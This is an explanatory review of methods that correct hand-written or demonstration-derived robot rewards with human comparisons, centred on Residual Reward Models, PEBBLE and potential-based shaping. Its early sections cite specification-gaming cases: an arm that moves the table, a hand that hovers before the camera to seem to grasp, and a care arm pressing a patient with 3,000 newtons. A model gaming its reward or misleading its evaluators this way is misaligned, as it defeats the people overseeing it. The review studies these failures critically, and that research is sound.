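# Human comparisons as a correction to engineered or demonstration-derived robot rewards

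## Rewards, comparisons and three ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot acts, a formula called the reward scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to raise its total score. Engineers usually write the reward by hand or infer it from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task. A reward can also come from comparisons. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one, and a neural network learns a reward that matches these choices.

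Hybrid methods use human comparisons to correct an existing reward. The argument for them is that most written rewards are nearly right, so correcting one should take far fewer comparisons than learning a new one. One objection is that an engineer could improve the formula directly in the time it takes to answer those comparisons.

### An arm that pushes a block

In *Push*, an open-source simulated task from the Farama Foundation, a seven-joint robot arm has to slide a block across a table to a target with its gripper locked shut. Twenty-five times a second, the control program reads the state, which consists of the positions and speeds of the gripper and the block, plus the position of the target. It responds with an action, a small displacement of the gripper. Training changes the policy, the rule that turns states into actions. A trajectory is one full run, by default 50 steps or two seconds.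 A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, such as the half-second in which the gripper first touches the block.

The task comes with two rewards. The sparse one gives −1 at every step until the block lies within 5 centimetres of the target, and 0 while it stays there. The dense one gives minus the distance, in metres, between block and target. If a block starts 20 centimetres from its target, an arm that never touches it collects 50 × (−0.2) = −10 under the dense reward, while an arm that slides it to the target at a steady pace over the first 20 steps collects about −2. Because the dense reward changes with every centimetre, the algorithm can learn from it long before the first success.

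The arm's owner also wants the table to stay in place and the block to stay undamaged, which neither formula covers. The ground-truth reward is the one that would express everything the owner wants, but in practice nobody has it written down. The base reward is the reward available before anyone collects a comparison, whether an engineer or a language model wrote it or an algorithm inferred it from demonstrations.

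### How written rewards go wrong

The simplest fault is a forgotten term. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, includes an arm trained on an early version of this pushing task that brought the block to the target by moving the table. Behaviour that scores highly on the written reward but fails at the intended task is called reward hacking. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a similar case with Lego. The arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A fuller reward would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the blue block, but it is easy to leave out a condition like these.

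Badly chosen weights can spoil a reward even when every term is sensible. Suppose an engineer wants to encourage contact and adds 1 point each time the gripper makes new contact with the block. The clean push now scores about −2 + 1 = −1. An arm that taps the block a dozen times and leaves it where it was scores −10 + 12 = 2, so training favours the tapping. At 0.1 points a touch, the totals are about −1.9 and −8.8, and the clean push scores higher. The engineer can't tell from the formula alone that 1 is too much and 0.1 is safe, because the difference appears only when the rewards add up over a run. The public list includes a real example, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

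Other terms can be exploited because they measure the goal indirectly. In another pushing experiment on the list, the reward came from an image classifier that estimated whether a green object had reached a red marker. When the robot moved its arm in a peculiar way, the classifier gave success a probability of 1.0 even though the object was not on the marker. The classifier's training images had not included failures of this kind.

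*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts the errors somewhat differently, into wrong weights, a wrong measure of the right concept, and a measure applied over too narrow a domain, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. Across four environments, the study found five cases in which training on the flawed reward lowered the true reward. In four cases, the behaviour changed abruptly as the learner became more capable. This fits a warning from Krakovna and colleagues that a strong algorithm can find an exploit that a weak one misses, so a formula that worked with an earlier algorithm may fail with a stronger one. Engineers mostly discover these faults by training a policy, watching it and editing the formula. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues report that 92% of the 24 practitioners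 they surveyed had arrived at their latest reward by trial and error.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

To learn from comparisons, an algorithm needs a rule that connects a reward to a choice between clips. Nearly all the work on robots uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. Write $R(\sigma)$ for the sum of the rewards over the steps of a segment $\sigma$. The probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

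$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)} + e^{R(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2))}}$$

Suppose one clip shows the arm pushing the block towards the target, with a summed reward of 4, and the other shows it pushing slightly off course, with a sum of 3. The difference is 1, so the model gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, that the person picks the first clip. Sums of 104 and 103 also give 73%, because only the difference counts, so adding a constant to the reward at every step has no effect when the clips are equally long. Doubling the original sums to 8 and 6 raises the probability to 88%, so the scale of the reward reflects how consistently people choose.

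Learning runs the rule backwards. The rewards are unknown and the choices are known, so the algorithm adjusts a reward network until the choices become probable. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all recorded comparisons:

$$L = -\big[\,y \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + (1-y)\log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second, and ½ for a tie. In the worked case, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second. The less expected answer also has a larger effect on the network, because the slope of the loss with respect to the difference in sums has magnitude 0.73 for that answer and 0.27 for the expected one. Each answer changes the rewards of every step in both clips, but the loss doesn't identify which step was responsible for the choice,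 which is one reason a single comparison provides so little information.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) presents the standard method for learning from scratch, with no base reward. The robot first explores without a task, earning a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, because a teacher can't meaningfully compare clips of random twitching. The teacher then compares pairs of segments for which the current reward model's predictions are least certain, and the reward networks are fitted to the answers. The policy trains on the learned reward, and the cycle repeats. Whenever the reward changes, PEBBLE recomputes it for all stored experience so that old data stays usable. With 1,400 comparisons, all made by a program rather than a person, it matched policies trained directly on the ground-truth reward in three simulated running and walking tasks.

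Lee and colleagues also labelled some comparisons of one-second clips themselves, using at most an hour of human time. A simulated walker trained on the benchmark's engineered reward had reached the maximum score while using only one leg. After 200 comparisons, a walker trained with PEBBLE used both. However, the test used the benchmark's reward unmodified, and an engineer who noticed the one-legged gait might have added a term to penalize it.

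Harder tasks need more comparisons. The simulated manipulation experiments in *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) usually collect 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 over a full run. At ten seconds each, these would take a person about fourteen hours for a single skill such as pressing a button. Each answer carries at most one bit, whereas the dense pushing reward supplies a number at every step. The network also has to learn things an engineer could quickly have written into the reward, such as that the gripper should go near the block. Comparisons don't rule out reward hacking either. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand, trained from human judgements, that hovered between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

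### Scripted teachers

Ten runs at fourteen hours each would take a human labeller 140 hours, so most experiments use a scripted teacher. A scripted teacher is a program that sums a ground-truth reward, hidden from the learner, over both segments and reports which total is larger. It is fast, and it also lets researchers measure the final policy against the reward that produced the labels. They can't do this with a human labeller because they can't observe that person's standards directly.

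People are less reliable than this scripted teacher, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference learning, defines flawed versions of it. If two segments have total rewards of 4 and 3, the perfect teacher always picks the first, while a stochastic teacher following the Bradley-Terry model picks it 73% of the time. A mistake-prone teacher reverses one answer in ten. Others declare a tie when the totals are close, skip a pair when both segments are poor, or give more weight to the end of a segment. PEBBLE and an older method performed well with ties and skipped pairs, but often did badly when the teacher could give wrong answers.

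These variants are still programs with an engineered reward inside. *Preference Transformer* (2023) trained reward models on labels from people and from scripted teachers. It found that the two kinds of teacher disagreed, and that on some easy locomotion tasks older methods did better with the scripted labels. It warns that evaluations with scripted teachers can mislead. Hybrid methods face a further difficulty, because if a scripted teacher can label a task, somebody has already written a good reward for it. Such an experiment can measure how quickly comparisons recover that reward from a worse one, but it cannot show that people's judgements contain anything an engineer would have left out.

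### Three hybrids and the controls they need

One kind of hybrid adds a learned correction $g$ to a written reward, so the robot trains on $r_{\text{base}} + g$. The comparisons train only $g$, with the same cross-entropy loss. For the pushing arm, the written reward would measure the block's distance from the target, and the correction would learn to subtract points when the table moves. Cao and colleagues use this design to reduce the number of comparisons needed, and Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use it to correct rewards that robots and other agents exploit.

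Another kind uses comparisons to refine a reward inferred from demonstrations. If a careful operator pushes the block slowly in all ten recordings, it is unclear whether the slowness mattered or was only habit. People can resolve this by comparing a slow push with a fast one.

A hybrid can also start from imperfect demonstrations and a ranking of them, without a finished base reward. For example, people rank clumsy pushes from worst to best, and the network learns a reward that is higher for better-ranked pushes. Ideally, the learned reward is higher still for pushes better than any demonstrated, so the robot can outperform its demonstrators.

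Evaluating any of these methods requires three controls. Suppose a pushing arm succeeds in 90% of its runs after training on a base reward and 400 comparisons. Training on the base reward alone would show whether the comparisons helped. Training from scratch on the same 400 comparisons might also reach 90%, in which case the base reward was superfluous. The third control is engineering alone with equal effort. Answering 400 comparisons at ten seconds each takes a little over an hour, and an engineer with that hour and the same number of training runs might have reached 90% by editing the reward formula. This last control determines whether correcting a reward is a practical use of comparisons.

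Reward engineering has also become a harder control to beat because it is no longer only manual. Language models now write reward code, train policies on it, read the results and revise the code. *RDA* (Reward Design Agent, 2026) reports that such systems achieved higher success rates than human-designed rewards on ManiSkill, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six of these methods under equal training budgets, then outperformed them by combining a few simple design choices.

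An evaluation of these methods has to cover how the robot behaves as well as what it scores. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that high-scoring policies often moved strangely. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and two of the paper's authors, who watched the policies, judged all 9 unnatural. In a simulated care task, a robot arm scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

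## Learning an added correction to a hand-written reward

Cao and colleagues' Residual Reward Models are the clearest example of a learned correction added to a base reward. The researchers have since revised their paper, and the two versions differ in their experiments and in their findings about wrong labels.

### Correcting actions and correcting rewards

The idea comes from robot control, where researchers had corrected a controller's actions instead of its reward. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, took an existing controller $\pi(s)$ and trained a network $f$ whose output they added to the controller's action:

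$$\pi_{\text{new}}(s) = \pi(s) + f(s)$$

The network that learns the correction starts with its last layer set to zero, so the robot at first behaves exactly as it did under the hand-designed controller. In one block-pushing task, that controller suited a block with a friction coefficient of 1.0 but pushed it off the table when the coefficient dropped to 0.18. After a million simulated steps, the learned correction had fixed the push, while a policy trained from scratch for equally long never touched the block.

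At about the same time, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to a real robot arm in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*. The arm had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. When the standing blocks were misaligned, the hand-engineered controller succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts and the corrected one in 15.

Both teams trained the addition on a reward they had written themselves, so their methods could improve how well the robot pursued that reward but couldn't change the reward itself. If the reward ignores whether the table slides, a corrected controller may just become better at sliding the table. Correcting the reward can remove this fault.

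The disadvantage of correcting a reward rather than a controller is that the robot still has to learn every movement, even if the reward is nearly perfect, whereas a nearly perfect controller works immediately. However, the reward is no longer needed once the policy is trained, while a corrected controller requires running both the old controller and the network for as long as the robot works.

### How the correction is learned

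Residual Reward Models train the robot on the sum

$$\hat r(s,a) = r_{\text{base}}(s,a) + g\big(s,\,a,\,r_{\text{base}}(s,a)\big)$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $g$ the correction. The base never changes. The correction network receives the base's value as an extra input, so it can learn a rule such as "halve the base" or "reverse it" without first reconstructing the base's formula from raw positions.

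The comparisons train $g$ through the Bradley-Terry model, applied to the sum of the base reward and $g$. Suppose two clips of the pushing arm have base totals of −4 and −5, but the person picks the second because the table moved in the first. The base alone gives that choice a probability of 27%, for a loss of 1.31. If $g$ learns to subtract 3 points from the first clip because the table moved, the totals become −7 and −5, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. When the base already gives the person's choice a high probability, the loss is small and the comparison changes $g$ little.

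Cao and colleagues justify the sum as a most-probable estimate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward given the comparisons is proportional to the probability of the comparisons under that reward, times the probability the reward had beforehand. They assume that the right reward lies somewhere around the base, with a Gaussian distribution of standard deviation $\sigma$. After taking logarithms, the most probable reward is the one that minimises

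$$L + \frac{(r - r_{\text{base}})^2}{2\sigma^2} = L + \frac{g^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss on the comparisons. The second term is a penalty on large corrections, and $\sigma$ expresses how far the engineer distrusts the formula. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a correction of 0.1 costs 0.02 and a correction of 1 costs 2. (The derivation averages the comparison term over all comparisons but leaves the penalty whole. Treated consistently, the penalty would shrink as comparisons accumulate, so that evidence gradually outweighed the engineer's guess.)

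The algorithm they run has no such penalty. Instead, the network ends in a tanh function, which limits the correction to between −1 and 1. The Gaussian penalizes every increase in the correction's size, so where the comparisons give no evidence, the correction falls back to zero and leaves the base reward unchanged. The tanh doesn't penalize corrections within its limits, so in situations that no comparison covers, the correction is whatever the network extrapolates.

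The scale of the base reward also matters, because a correction of at most 1 per step can outweigh a small base reward but not a large one. The paper therefore refers to normalised distances, but in the first version every normalising constant is 1, so the base reward uses the distances as measured. In the revised version, the main text and appendix give different descriptions of the normalisation, with a note that the difference does not affect any of the experiments.

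The training loop is the one Lee and colleagues designed for PEBBLE. After each round of comparisons, the program fits the correction, an ensemble of three small networks, to all the answers so far and recomputes the total reward of every stored step. The only procedural change is that the robot skips PEBBLE's opening exploration. The base reward gives the robot a goal from the first step, so even the earliest clips should show attempts that a teacher can judge.

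### Three kinds of base reward

The main experiments use Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The first version of the paper covers five of them: pressing a button, sweeping a puck into a hole, opening a door, opening a window and unlocking a door. The revised version adds tasks from DM-Control, a suite of simulated bodies that mostly have to walk, run or balance, and repeats each run with ten random seeds instead of five. In both versions, the labels come from a scripted teacher that uses the benchmark's engineered reward.

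The simplest base rewards are distance heuristics. One is minus the distance from the object to its target, another is minus the distance from the gripper to the object, and a third is their sum. An engineer could write any of them in minutes, but they resemble the reward used to produce the labels. For the button task, the benchmark's reward gives up to 2 points for bringing the gripper to the button and up to 8 for pushing the button in, both computed from the same distances as the heuristics.

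The revised version also tests base rewards that GPT-5, a language model, wrote as code. Only the best of five candidates is kept, so some selection takes place before the first comparison.

The remaining kind of base reward is inferred from 50 demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the robot's. The demonstrations came from an agent trained on the ground-truth reward, so this base contains no human skill and already contains indirect information about the ground-truth reward, which the comparisons were supposed to provide.

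### Results with a perfect teacher

The first version reports success rates averaged over the whole of training, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the runs, so a method scores well by learning early as well as by reaching a high final success rate. The middle four columns show Residual Reward Models with different bases, and the last column shows a policy trained directly on the ground-truth reward.

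| Task | PEBBLE, no base | Object to target | Gripper to object | Both distances | Inferred from demonstrations | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 70.6% | 75.7% | 86.6% | 88.1% | 74.4% | 91.4% |
| Sweep puck | 28.2% | 32.3% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 40.8% | 79.8% |
| Open window | 84.4% | 89.8% | 87.6% | 87.9% | 86.4% | 92.0% |
| Unlock door | 73.7% | 74.0% | 78.7% | 76.3% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
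| Open door | 64.9% | 77.7% | 79.8% | 82.9% | 74.8% | 91.2% |
| Average | 64.4% | 69.9% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 71.2% | 89.0% |

Most of these figures have a margin of five to eight points either way. When the base reward includes both distances, the advantage over PEBBLE is clear on the button, puck and door-opening tasks, but within the margin on the window and lock tasks.

Rewarding only the distance from gripper to object did nearly as well as rewarding both distances. Cao and colleagues conclude that a base reward should cover the first stage of a task. This is plausible because the distance from object to target stays constant until the arm touches the object, so it gives the robot nothing to learn from early in training. They slightly overstate the result when they say the gripper distance always beats the object distance, because the object distance did better on the window task, though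 by a margin too small to mean much.

The same addition also sped up two other preference-learning methods, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net. One Meta-Reward-Net test, on the button task, used only 100 comparisons. But when the researchers replaced the underlying learning algorithm with PPO, which can't reuse old experience, the puck task remained mostly unsolved after three million steps. The success rate reached 20% with a base reward and about 10% without one.

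Working from camera images is harder because the object's position is no longer available once it has moved. The heuristics could use only its initial position, and one of them only subtracted a point whenever the gripper left a permitted region. PEBBLE averaged 1.6% on the puck task from images. A base that rewarded closeness to the puck's initial position raised this to 44.9%, and a base inferred from 100 demonstrations raised it to 66.4%. The inferred base had an unfair advantage because it came with an image-processing network trained on the demonstrations. When the researchers gave that network to every method, PEBBLE still did badly on the puck task, while the heuristic bases matched the inferred one and sometimes did better.

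### Fewer labels

Over a million steps, the first version's runs use 10,000 comparisons, or about 28 hours of human labelling. The method looks best with smaller budgets, which are the more practical test. On the button task, cutting the total from 5,000 comparisons to 1,000 lowered PEBBLE's final success rate from 93.6% to 59%, while the method with both distances as the base stayed at about 97%. On the puck task with 5,000 comparisons, PEBBLE finished at 38% and the method with the same base at 96%. Asking questions every 20,000 steps instead of every 5,000 had a similar effect on the button task, where PEBBLE finished at 54.6% and the method with both distances at 100%.

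A weak base reward doesn't give this protection. With 1,000 comparisons on the button task, the reward inferred from demonstrations finished at 45.6%, below learning from scratch.

The success rate may also have stayed at 97% because the base reward was responsible for most of the success. Cao and colleagues say that the combined distances are comparable to the true reward on most of their tasks, and that a policy can often learn quickly from them without correction. If so, the number of comparisons would hardly affect the success rate, and an engineer could have skipped the comparisons.

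### Wrong labels

The scripted teacher in these tests never makes a mistake, so Cao and colleagues also used the stochastic and mistake-prone teachers from the benchmark by Lee and colleagues. The stochastic teacher, which follows the Bradley-Terry model, lowered performance only slightly on the button task, where PEBBLE averaged 75.1% over training and the base with both distances averaged 86.4%.

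This is a mild test because the rewards are large. The benchmark's reward runs up to 10 points per step, and a segment has 50 steps. If one segment is better by only 0.1 points per step, the totals differ by 5 and the teacher picks the better segment 99.3% of the time. The teacher makes mistakes mainly when the two segments are almost equally good.

The mistake-prone teacher, with one label in ten reversed, did far more harm. In the first version of the paper, PEBBLE's average fell to 18.4%, and the method with both distances reached only 33.4%. With the object-to-target distance as its base, the method did no better than PEBBLE. The researchers concluded that they could not fully solve the problem because the correction still depends on correct labels. The revised version, also with 10% of the labels wrong, reports 98.8% success with the heuristic base and 16.0% for PEBBLE.

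The first pair of figures averages over training, so the two pairs may not be directly comparable, but the earlier conclusion was also clearly negative. Because the versions differ so much, tolerance of wrong labels is the least settled of the paper's findings.

PEBBLE is also a weak baseline here because it is known to handle mistaken labels poorly. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by comparing each label with the current reward model's prediction. It discards labels that strongly contradict the prediction and reverses those that contradict it most. Residual Reward Models have not been compared directly with RIME, so it is unknown whether a base reward protects against wrong labels better than filtering them does.

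### How much the base contributes

To separate the effects of the reward's two parts, Cao and colleagues trained policies on the base alone. On the door-unlocking task, no base exceeded 60% success, and adding the correction raised the rate to 100%, so the comparisons helped. But PEBBLE, which learns from comparisons without a base, also does well on this task. Its success rate averaged 73.7% over training, within the margin of error of the 76.3% for the correction combined with a base that used both distances. Adding the base therefore gained little over using comparisons alone. On most of the other tasks, a base with both distances could achieve much of the performance without comparisons.

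The image experiments are better evidence for combining a hand-written reward with a learned correction. On the puck task, the success rate was almost 0% with a heuristic base alone and 1.6% with PEBBLE, which learns its reward from comparisons alone. It averaged 44.9% with the initial-distance base plus a correction.

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) later tested the same division more widely. It adds a correction learned from images to a reward written as code, and clips each to between −0.5 and 0.5 so that neither can dominate the sum. A vision-language model gave all the preference labels, about 500 per Meta-World task. Over seven of these tasks, success averaged 83% with the final code reward, 59% with the learned part alone, and 99% with their sum. For pressing a button, the figures were 59%, 9% and 100%.

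However, the code reward in this comparison had already used the labels, because the system repeatedly kept whichever version of the code agreed best with them. Before this selection, the initial code averaged 53%. The rise to 83% was larger than the gain the learned correction then added, although the later code also benefited from information about the policy's performance. This suggests that robot engineers could use comparisons with less effort by choosing among candidate formulas with them before training any correction.

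Cao and colleagues also tried bases that should have been useless or harmful. They reversed the sign of the combined distances, so the base rewarded the arm for staying away from the object and keeping the object away from its target. A policy trained on this base alone learned nothing useful, but one trained on the base plus a correction reached 100% success. In the revised version, random bases also succeed.

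A base reward that favors the wrong behavior can still be informative. The negated distances track progress perfectly but with the wrong sign, and the correction network receives their value as an input, so it only has to learn that lower is better. In the first version's measurements, the negated base dominated the total reward for about 30,000 steps. By 50,000 steps, after about 500 comparisons, the total reward agreed with the ground truth on almost every pair. The distances are also small enough for a correction of at most 1 per step to overturn them, but it could not overturn a base on a larger scale.

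A random base has no such hidden signal, so when training with one succeeds, the success must come mainly from the comparisons. This is unsurprising with thousands of labels from a perfect teacher, since PEBBLE also learns several of these tasks without any base. Eventual success is therefore weak evidence that a base was good.

The choice of base affects how quickly the robot learns and how many labels it needs. On the door-unlocking task, the robot learned more slowly with the negated base than with PEBBLE, which uses no hand-written formula. A base of zero also did slightly worse than PEBBLE, probably because the correction method skips the opening exploration. Running the negated and random bases with only 500 or 1,000 comparisons in total would be a more demanding test, because the network would have little evidence to spare for correcting a bad formula.

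The method can recover from a reversed sign, but it may not be able to repair a reward that a robot has learned to exploit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the standard procedure, which they equate with the one Cao and colleagues used, performs substantially worse than their own on tasks designed to provoke reward hacking.

### Volunteers and a real arm

Five volunteers replaced the scripted teacher in one experiment on the window task. They answered 400 queries, 20 at a time, during the first 200,000 steps of training. The method learned faster than PEBBLE when its base reward was the distance from object to target.

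The volunteers saw each segment's cumulative reward displayed above its animation. The researchers included it to help people avoid declaring ties in close cases. They point out that people didn't simply follow the number, and show comparisons in which most preferred the segment with the lower total. Even so, the number could have influenced any answer, so the labels mix human judgement with an engineered score. The window task is also the one PEBBLE handles best, so a base has little room to help, and the experiment included no run on the base alone. The experiment shows that people can operate the system, but it can't show that they noticed anything the formula lacked.

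The last experiments used a Franka arm, a seven-jointed robot common in research laboratories. The arm had to reach a cube, push it to a goal, or, in a task called Pick-and-Reach, pick it up and carry it to a goal. Cao and colleagues trained every policy in simulation, with synthetic labels computed from each task's true reward, and then transferred the policies to the real arm. Each success rate comes from three training runs with 20 attempts each. They compared the method only with PEBBLE.

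On the two easier tasks, the base mostly reduced training time. After 600,000 training steps, the pushing policies succeeded in 70% of attempts with a base and 50% without one, but by 800,000 steps the rates were 95% and 90%, a difference of three attempts in sixty. In reaching for the cube, both methods had a success rate of 93.3% after 100,000 steps. The largest gap in the paper was on Pick-and-Reach, where the policies trained with a base succeeded in 95% of attempts at 800,000 steps and PEBBLE's never succeeded.

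The true reward for Pick-and-Reach has one term for bringing the gripper to the cube and one for bringing the cube to its goal. The base reward was minus the distance from gripper to cube, so it covered the first term, and the comparisons had to supply the second. The comparisons were probably essential, since the base reward alone gives a policy nothing for carrying the cube. Still, the labels came from the true reward, so the researchers could have trained the arm on it directly.

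## What an added correction can and cannot change

Every ground-truth reward equals the base reward plus some correction, because the correction can be the difference between the two. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from this identity, which holds for any base reward, even a random one. The additive form can therefore represent any ground-truth reward, as long as the correction network receives the right inputs and has no limit on its output. It reduces the number of human comparisons needed only when the correction is easier to learn than the whole reward.

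### When the correction is simpler, and when it isn't

In a small grid world used by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a robot waters tomatoes by visiting their squares. The ground-truth reward function rewards only the first visit to each square. The base reward function does the same but also rewards the robot for standing on a sprinkler square, from which all the tomatoes look watered. The correction is simple because it only has to cancel the reward on that one square.

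A reward learned from scratch also has to capture the rule that only the first visit to each tomato square counts. After 1,800 comparisons from a scripted teacher, the learned reward still counted every entry into a tomato square, so the robot stayed at a single tomato. The comparisons had shown that visiting more tomato squares was better, which is consistent with counting either first visits or every entry.

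In other cases, the correction is more complicated than the reward. Cao and colleagues publish a base reward that GPT-5 wrote for a simulated two-legged walker. The benchmark's own reward rises steadily with speed up to 1 metre per second and then stays level. GPT-5's version is almost flat at low speeds, peaks at 1 metre per second and falls at higher speeds. The table gives both rewards per step, relative to standing still, as calculated from their formulas for a walker with perfect posture.

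| Speed (m/s) | Ground-truth reward | GPT-5's base reward | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.01 | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.14 | +0.28 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.61 | +0.02 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.14 | +0.70 |

GPT-5's rewards were the best bases on the robot-arm tasks, but on the walking tasks the robot learned more slowly with them than with a base that only measured how upright the torso was. The ground-truth reward rises with speed and then levels off. The upright-torso base ignores speed, so its correction only has to add this rise and plateau, while the correction to GPT-5's reward rises, dips below zero and rises again. This added complexity may not be the whole explanation, because GPT-5's formula also gives half its maximum reward for standing still, which could have slowed the robot's early practice.

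### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

Some additions to a reward guide learning without changing which policy is best. Others are meant only as guidance but change the goal by accident. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a bicycle that moves along a row of positions towards a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point per move. If an engineer adds 3 points for every forward move, the bicycle gains 2 points by going forward and loses 1 by going back. It can then ride back and forth forever, gaining 1 point per round trip. The slides also quote a real case from 1998, in which a simulated bicycle was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalised for riding away, and learned to ride in circles.

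Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the additions that avoid this problem. The engineer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With no discounting and a potential that rises by 3 at each position, going forward pays 3 and going back takes 3 away. A back-and-forth cycle then costs 2 points, as it did before the addition.

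This method, called potential-based shaping, works because in any state it lowers the expected future total of every action by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action remains the best. In a task that ends, the potential of the final state must be zero. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of addition preserves the best action in every environment. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for some learning algorithms, this shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with better estimates of how good each action is.

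The theorem also means that a potential-based correction can't change which policy is best under the base reward. If that policy is wrong, the correction must include a term that isn't potential-based. For example, to stop the pushing arm from moving the table, the correction has to subtract points that the robot can't recover. With a potential-based penalty, the robot would regain them by the end of the run.

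Engineers usually can't tell from the formula which terms guide learning and which define the goal. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler bonuses without this guarantee. Many of these bonuses are harmless in their particular task. In the earlier pushing example, the clean push still scored higher after a bonus of 0.1 points per touch was added.

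### What comparisons leave undetermined

Different rewards can lead to exactly the same comparisons, and no amount of comparison data will tell those rewards apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much uncertainty about the reward remains after unlimited comparisons, assuming the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

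Comparisons of whole runs can't determine potential-based shaping if every starting state has the same potential, because the bonuses along each run cancel, leaving the same constant for every run. This ambiguity is harmless because shaping doesn't affect the best policy. Comparisons of segments reveal shaping because a segment can begin and end anywhere, so its bonuses don't cancel. In theory, segment comparisons determine the reward of every step that can physically occur.

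That result requires comparisons between segments of different lengths. Robot experiments normally use segments of equal length, which leave any constant added to the reward at each step undetermined. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this can reverse the goal when a run ends on success. Suppose the pushing arm receives −0.2 at each step until the block reaches its target and the run ends. A correction of +0.5 at every step fits the comparisons as well as no correction does, but the robot now receives 0.3 for every step it delays. This can happen despite the base reward because the constant in the correction is still undetermined. Making every run equally long prevents it.

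A teacher who never makes mistakes also reveals less than one who follows the Bradley-Terry model. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a robot can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a perfect teacher ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, so the labels are identical. A Bradley-Terry teacher's error rate would reveal the sizes of the gaps. Most experiments with corrections use a perfect scripted teacher, so that information has to come from another source, which could be a base reward with sensible weights.

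### Mistaking guidance for an error

Because segment comparisons reveal shaping, a correction learned from them can also remove it. A segment's return is the sum of its rewards. In an invented example, segment A has a true return of 2 and no shaping bonus, while segment B has a true return of 1 and a bonus of 5 for progress. The base reward totals 2 for A and 6 for B, which implies a 98% probability that a person prefers B.

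A labeller who judges by true return prefers A. To match the true gap, the correction has to lower B by 5 points relative to A, which exactly cancels the bonus. If the bonus was potential-based, it hadn't changed which policy was best, so the correction removes useful guidance without improving the best policy.

People may not judge this way, however. Knox and colleagues propose that they judge by regret, which measures how much a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If nothing in the environment is random,

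$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{return} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where $V^*$ is the highest total reward still obtainable from a state. Regret is never negative, because no segment can do better than the best behaviour.

Suppose both segments start in states from which the robot can earn 10 points. Segment A collects 2 points but leaves the block wedged in a corner, where the robot can earn only 4 more, so its regret is 10 − (2 + 4) = 4. Segment B collects only 1 point but puts the gripper in position for an easy push, from which the robot can earn 9 more, so its regret is 10 − (1 + 9) = 0. A labeller who judges by regret prefers B by 4 points. Regret computed from the base reward has the same gap, so the correction can stay at zero.

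To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a grid, with rewards expressed as dollars, and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. Regret predicted the answers better than return did, with a loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69. The advantage is modest, since these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57% and 54% for the answers people gave. With more than about 180 comparisons, both models led to near-optimal policies, but with fewer, regret did so more often. The result may not carry over to robots, where people have no list of dollar rewards to learn and may not recognise the best movement.

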